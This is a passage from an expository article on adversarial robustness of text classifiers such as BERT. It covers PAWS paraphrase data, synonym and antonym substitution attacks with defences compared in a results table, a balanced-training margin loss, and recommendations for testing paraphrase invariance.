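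Zhang and colleagues first trained BERT on pairs of questions from Quora, where most pairs with the same words are paraphrases. It reached 90.5% accuracy on other Quora pairs but only 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Answering "paraphrase" every time would score about 31%, so BERT had learned almost nothing about word order from the original data. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% and left its accuracy on Quora unchanged.

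A model can learn to detect a change of meaning without losing accuracy on ordinary examples if it can represent word order. A model that did not represent word order across a sentence improved by only one percentage point with the same extra data.

The benefit of this training also carried over partly to a new source of text. Another classifier, DIIN, scored 46.0 out of 100 on Wikipedia pairs, measured by area under the precision–recall curve, after training on ordinary Quora data. It scored 70.5 when its training included the Quora PAWS pairs, and 92.9 after training on Wikipedia PAWS pairs. These pairs all involve similar rearrangements, so a classifier that handles them may still fail on other kinds of non-paraphrase.

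### Fixing one error can worsen the other

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured both errors in the same models. They tested for oversensitivity, which they call fickleness, by replacing words with synonyms and checking whether the prediction changed. They tested for over-invariance, which they call obstinacy, by replacing one word with its opposite and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. The table gives the results for BERT on textual entailment.

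| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial training on synonyms (A2T) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER was easily the best defence against synonyms and the worst against antonyms. On a similar model, RoBERTa, it raised the success rate of antonym attacks even more, from 56% to 67%. Ordinary accuracy barely changed in either case, so a standard test would have shown SAFER's benefit but not the greater vulnerability to antonyms.

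A likely reason is that distance in the model's vector space doesn't match meaning. Suppose a harmless synonym swap lies 0.3 from the original and a harmful antonym swap lies 0.2 from it. Training the model to give the same answer everywhere within 0.3 makes it handle the synonym correctly and the antonym incorrectly. Tramèr and colleagues studied the image version of this trade-off.

Balanced training tries to correct the distances themselves. Its most effective version adds this term to the usual loss:

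max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

Here x_s is the synonym version, x_a is the antonym version, and d is the distance between representations. The term is zero only when the antonym version is farther than the synonym version by at least the margin m. Training with this term reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, although synonym attacks still succeeded more than twice as often as against SAFER.

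The trade-off does not always occur. A2T reduced BERT's synonym errors without increasing its antonym errors, and on the Quora task it reduced both. When Chen and colleagues added or removed "not" instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on Quora but no significant trade-off on entailment. Their tests changed single words, so they are only indirect evidence about rewording whole sentences.

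Some of the antonym successes are not errors either. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a sentence praises the weather and then suggests going out. Changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the sentence entails that we should do something outdoors. The absolute rates are therefore too high, but the same problem affects every row of the table, so the training methods can still be compared.

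### What a sound test must measure

A test of invariance should use rewordings that people have checked for equivalence before any model answers them. Some should come from paraphrasers or styles absent from training. The test should count how many groups of equivalent questions the model answers correctly in every wording, because a model that is consistently wrong would score perfectly on agreement alone. For open-ended requests, it should compare the quality of the answers across wordings.

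The other half of the test needs small edits that change the correct answer, such as swapping the two places in the flight query, reversing a comparison or adding "not". People should check the new answers too. A model should pass only if it gives the new correct answer, because it can switch from one wrong answer to another.

Separate averages for paraphrases and meaning-changing edits don't show how often a model handles both correctly. If a model answers every equivalent wording correctly in 80% of groups and the meaning-changing edit correctly in 80% of groups, it could succeed at both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of groups. The fairest single measure is the share of groups in which the model gets everything right. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores zero on this measure, even though it is perfectly consistent.

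The trained model should then be searched again for both kinds of error, with as many attempts as before training. People need to check the results, because faulty paraphrases make up a larger share of the apparent failures as a model improves. Chen and colleagues come closest to this standard because they run new attacks on each trained model in both directions. But their attacks use the same kinds of synonym and antonym swaps as the training, so they don't show how the models would handle a completely rewritten sentence.
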